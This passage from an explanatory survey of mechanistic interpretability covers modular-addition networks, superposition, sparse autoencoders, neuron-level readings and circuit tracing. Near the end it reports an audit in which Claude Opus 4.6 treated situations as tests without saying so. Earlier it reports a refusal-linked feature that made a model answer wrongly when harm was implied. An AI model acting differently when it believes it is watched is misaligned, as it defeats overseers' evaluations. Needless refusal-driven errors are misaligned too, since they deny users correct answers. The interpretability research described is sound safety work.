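Adding a number corresponds to rotating by an angle. Subtracting 113 takes no extra step, because moving 113 places around the circle returns to the same point. The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so step 3 is an ordinary weighted sum.

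The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency could in principle identify the correct answer, but only by a tiny margin. With *k* = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores 1.4.

### Checking the method

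Some of the evidence for this account is how well it fits the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably large in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For each of these five, the output weights used two combinations of the hidden units, and the sine or cosine of w(a + b) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each combination. A formula with a single frequency also described 433 of the 512 hidden units well.

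A formula can fit closely and still miss the part that matters, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations that the output weights read | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

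Guessing with equal probabilities gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did no better than guessing without the ten combinations. Removing everything else slightly improved its performance. These results are stronger evidence than the fit, because the account could easily have failed these tests.

The same kind of test showed how grokking came about. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged the answers on training pairs, although the test loss had not yet improved. The network was therefore already developing the circle method while it still seemed only to have memorised. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours the method that needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar pressure,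 the networks did not grok.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

A later paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), calls the method above the Clock. It reports that very similar networks often solve the same task with a different method, the Pizza, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can abruptly switch it from one method to the other.

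The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the average from the centre determines the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the points are. On a clock face, 4 and 4 average to a point on the rim, while 1 and 7 lie opposite each other and average to the centre. Both pairs add up to 8, but the centre has no direction, so the average of 1 and 7 contains no information about their sum. Other frequencies can provide the missing information, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

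McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single one. A hidden unit with frequency 14 barely distinguishes the answers 9, 17 and 25, which are 8 apart, so it only narrows the answer down to a group. Each frequency groups the answers differently, and only the correct answer fits all the groups. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The network's groups can only be approximate because 113 is prime.

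McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in networks of several designs, but a network with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers uses every frequency. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed an algorithm's description is.

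Not every attempt to generalise the account has held up. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to other operations, such as combining permutations, by replacing the rotations with matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found that they used groups of permutations instead.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks use only a few frequencies for modular multiplication, as they do for addition, when the analysis arranges numbers by their exponents as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. The network multiplies by adding these exponents on a circle. Earlier analyses used a tool suited to addition, so the networks appeared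 to use all frequencies at once and to need a less readable method.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Why this network could be read

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The correct rule was known in advance, and a program can check all 12,769 inputs. There was already a standard tool, the Fourier transform, for separating periodic patterns into their frequencies. The network had only one task, and weight decay had removed much of what it didn't need. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures they used apply only to this task.

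A network that classifies photographs has none of these advantages, because nobody can list its possible inputs or state the rule it should have learned. The multiplication networks also show that a readable method can easily look unreadable to someone who doesn't know the right way to arrange the data.

One could also find the network's decision boundary without reading its internals, by recording its answer to each of the 12,769 pairs. Those answers alone don't reveal the method, because the Clock and the Pizza can give identical answers to every pair. The internal account explains why the network is right on pairs it has never seen.

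### Features as directions

In most networks, researchers don't know in advance which features to look for. They often start by assuming that each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of a layer's activations h (the linear representation hypothesis). The dot product h·v then measures how strongly the feature is present.

In the four-point network, h consists of the two hidden units' outputs, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. The direction (1, 0) measures s when s is positive. The direction (1, −2) gives the network's output apart from the constant −0.5. No direction measures x₁ alone, because the examples (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same activations.

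Many hidden units, or neurons, seem to mix several features, which makes them harder to interpret. The most famous example, as Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units.

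Two numbers can represent three features, for instance, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is present, measuring the first gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. All three features can then be read as long as they occur one at a time. If the first two occur together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The second number is hard to interpret by itself because it is positive for one feature and negative for another.

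A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate network that approximates the activations as

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N,

where the list of directions, the dictionary, is usually much longer than h. Training rewards it for reproducing h while keeping most of the strengths f at zero. In the example, a good dictionary would contain the three directions. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each direction is active and try to name it.

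A sparse autoencoder's approximation loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's output reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The lost information may be what matters for a difficult input. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June calls them a valuable tool.

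### Features that a network computes but does not use

Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the four-point network, computing ReLU(x₁), and give it an outgoing weight of zero. A probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the network's activations, can now recover x₁ perfectly. But the network's answer still depends only on the sum, so x₁ has no influence of its own.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, make this objection in general form. They argue that if a ReLU network treats two groups of inputs as different features, some layer must separate them with a flat surface. The reverse does not follow, because later layers can ignore the difference or merge the groups again. (Their proof of the first half assumes that some unit is on for only one of the groups. No unit in the four-point network distinguishes the positive examples from the negative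 ones in this way, although its hidden layer does separate them.)

One proposal is to look for directions among centroids instead of activations. Centroids are the centres of the power diagrams described earlier, and one can compute them as gradients. A centroid describes what a network component does to inputs near a given point, so it tends to leave out information that the component does not use.

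To test this, Walker and colleagues coloured the images in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ten colours. They varied how closely the colours matched the classes and trained five networks at each of six levels. They then used a probe to try to read an image's colour from either the activations that enter the network's final layers or the centroids of those layers. The probe could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and therefore useless for the task, but it could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that the colour helped to predict the class.

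The result at the random end supports the hypothesis, since the probe could no longer find a feature that the network had no reason to use. The result at the other end is harder to interpret because, if every class has its own colour, any probe that can identify the class can also identify the colour, even if the network does not rely on colour. Recolouring the test images and checking if the network's answers change would show whether it does.

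In larger models, sparse autoencoders trained on centroids produced features that were more useful for classifying new images than those trained on activations. Centroids also helped find a unit in the language model GPT-2 Large that earlier work had linked to the word "an". It scored higher than 99.8 per cent of the units in its layer. Walker and colleagues put the extra time for extracting centroids at 10 to 15 per cent, but in their test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B it took about five times as long as extracting activations.

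A centroid also describes a region incompletely, because it leaves out the radius, which Walker and colleagues did not study. In the four-point network, the output has the gradient (1, 1) at both (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3), so the two inputs have the same centroid, but the network labels the first negative and the second positive. The centroid shows which direction the output rises in, but not where it crosses zero, which is where the boundary lies.

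### Telling a good explanation from a plausible one

Someone who claims to have read a network should be able to predict its answers on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation. New inputs are a weak test if every plausible explanation predicts the same answer for them. "The sum is between 0.5 and 1.5" and "exactly one feature exceeds 0.5" both describe the network's answers on the four points, so a better test is a point where they disagree, such as (0.4, 0.4). The Clock and the Pizza may always give the same labels, but their internal signals differ. At a single frequency, the Pizza's signal should weaken when two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, while the Clock's should not.

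An explanation should also make testable predictions about what happens when someone changes a feature. In the four-point network, the second hidden unit is supposed to lower the output once the sum exceeds 1. If that is right, switching the unit off should remove the upper edge of the positive band and leave the lower edge where it is. The formula becomes ReLU(s) − 0.5, so (1, 1) should change from negative to positive, with an output of 1.5. Nothing should change where the sum is at most 1.

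Such experiments can mislead when they produce activations that no input would cause. The hidden values (0, 1) cannot occur in the four-point network, but the output formula still gives −2.5 for them. Training constrains a network's response to such values about as little as it constrains its response to inputs far from the data. Comparing the effect of an experiment with that of a random change of the same size is a useful check.

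Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on a large language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When a sentence before the question implied that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. The researchers traced the errors to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening the feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to these errors, but it doesn't show that the feature plays the same role elsewhere. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

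### Image classifiers and language models

Researchers disagree about how much of a large network they can read. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the early examples of superposition, now thinks researchers misread them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's units seemed interpretable. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car instead of one for each, but did not mix unrelated things.

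In the language model Qwen3-32B, a unit's positive and negative activations can have separate meanings. Counting each unit's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent have one main role, about 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one role, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also claims that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of units the network already had.

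A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of units more directly. AI agents wrote short descriptions of units in another Qwen model. A judge that saw only a unit's description could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a unit was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Random text is a fairly easy comparison, since a vague description can be enough to rule it out. The simulation is a harder test because it has to predict the strength of the response at each token.

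Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about a Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but the answer to both questions is "John". In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so reading one unit is rarely enough to explain an answer.

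The number of units involved may be a bigger obstacle than their meaning. For each token, Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they tested while raising the loss by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists every unit involved would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every unit had a clear meaning.

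Connections between features are hard to read too. In the example with three features in two numbers, the first two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so a later layer that reads one also picks up some of the other. The weights then appear to connect the two features, even if they never occur together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they study these weights in a single-layer transformer, and recall that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

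One response is to train networks in which most weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections to follow. This makes a new network easier to read but does not explain an existing one. Another is circuit tracing, which follows the features that lead to one particular answer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a version for GPT-2 that replaces the components in every layer with transcoders, sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce what a component does. The traced circuit belongs to the replacement, so researchers need to check how closely it matches the original model. It also explains only the answer to one prompt, not the whole boundary.

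Other methods translate activations into words without listing the units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings by independent methods.

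The two best-known industry teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading their output a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour.

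A partial reading can be useful for such purposes, though simpler tools are also available. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.
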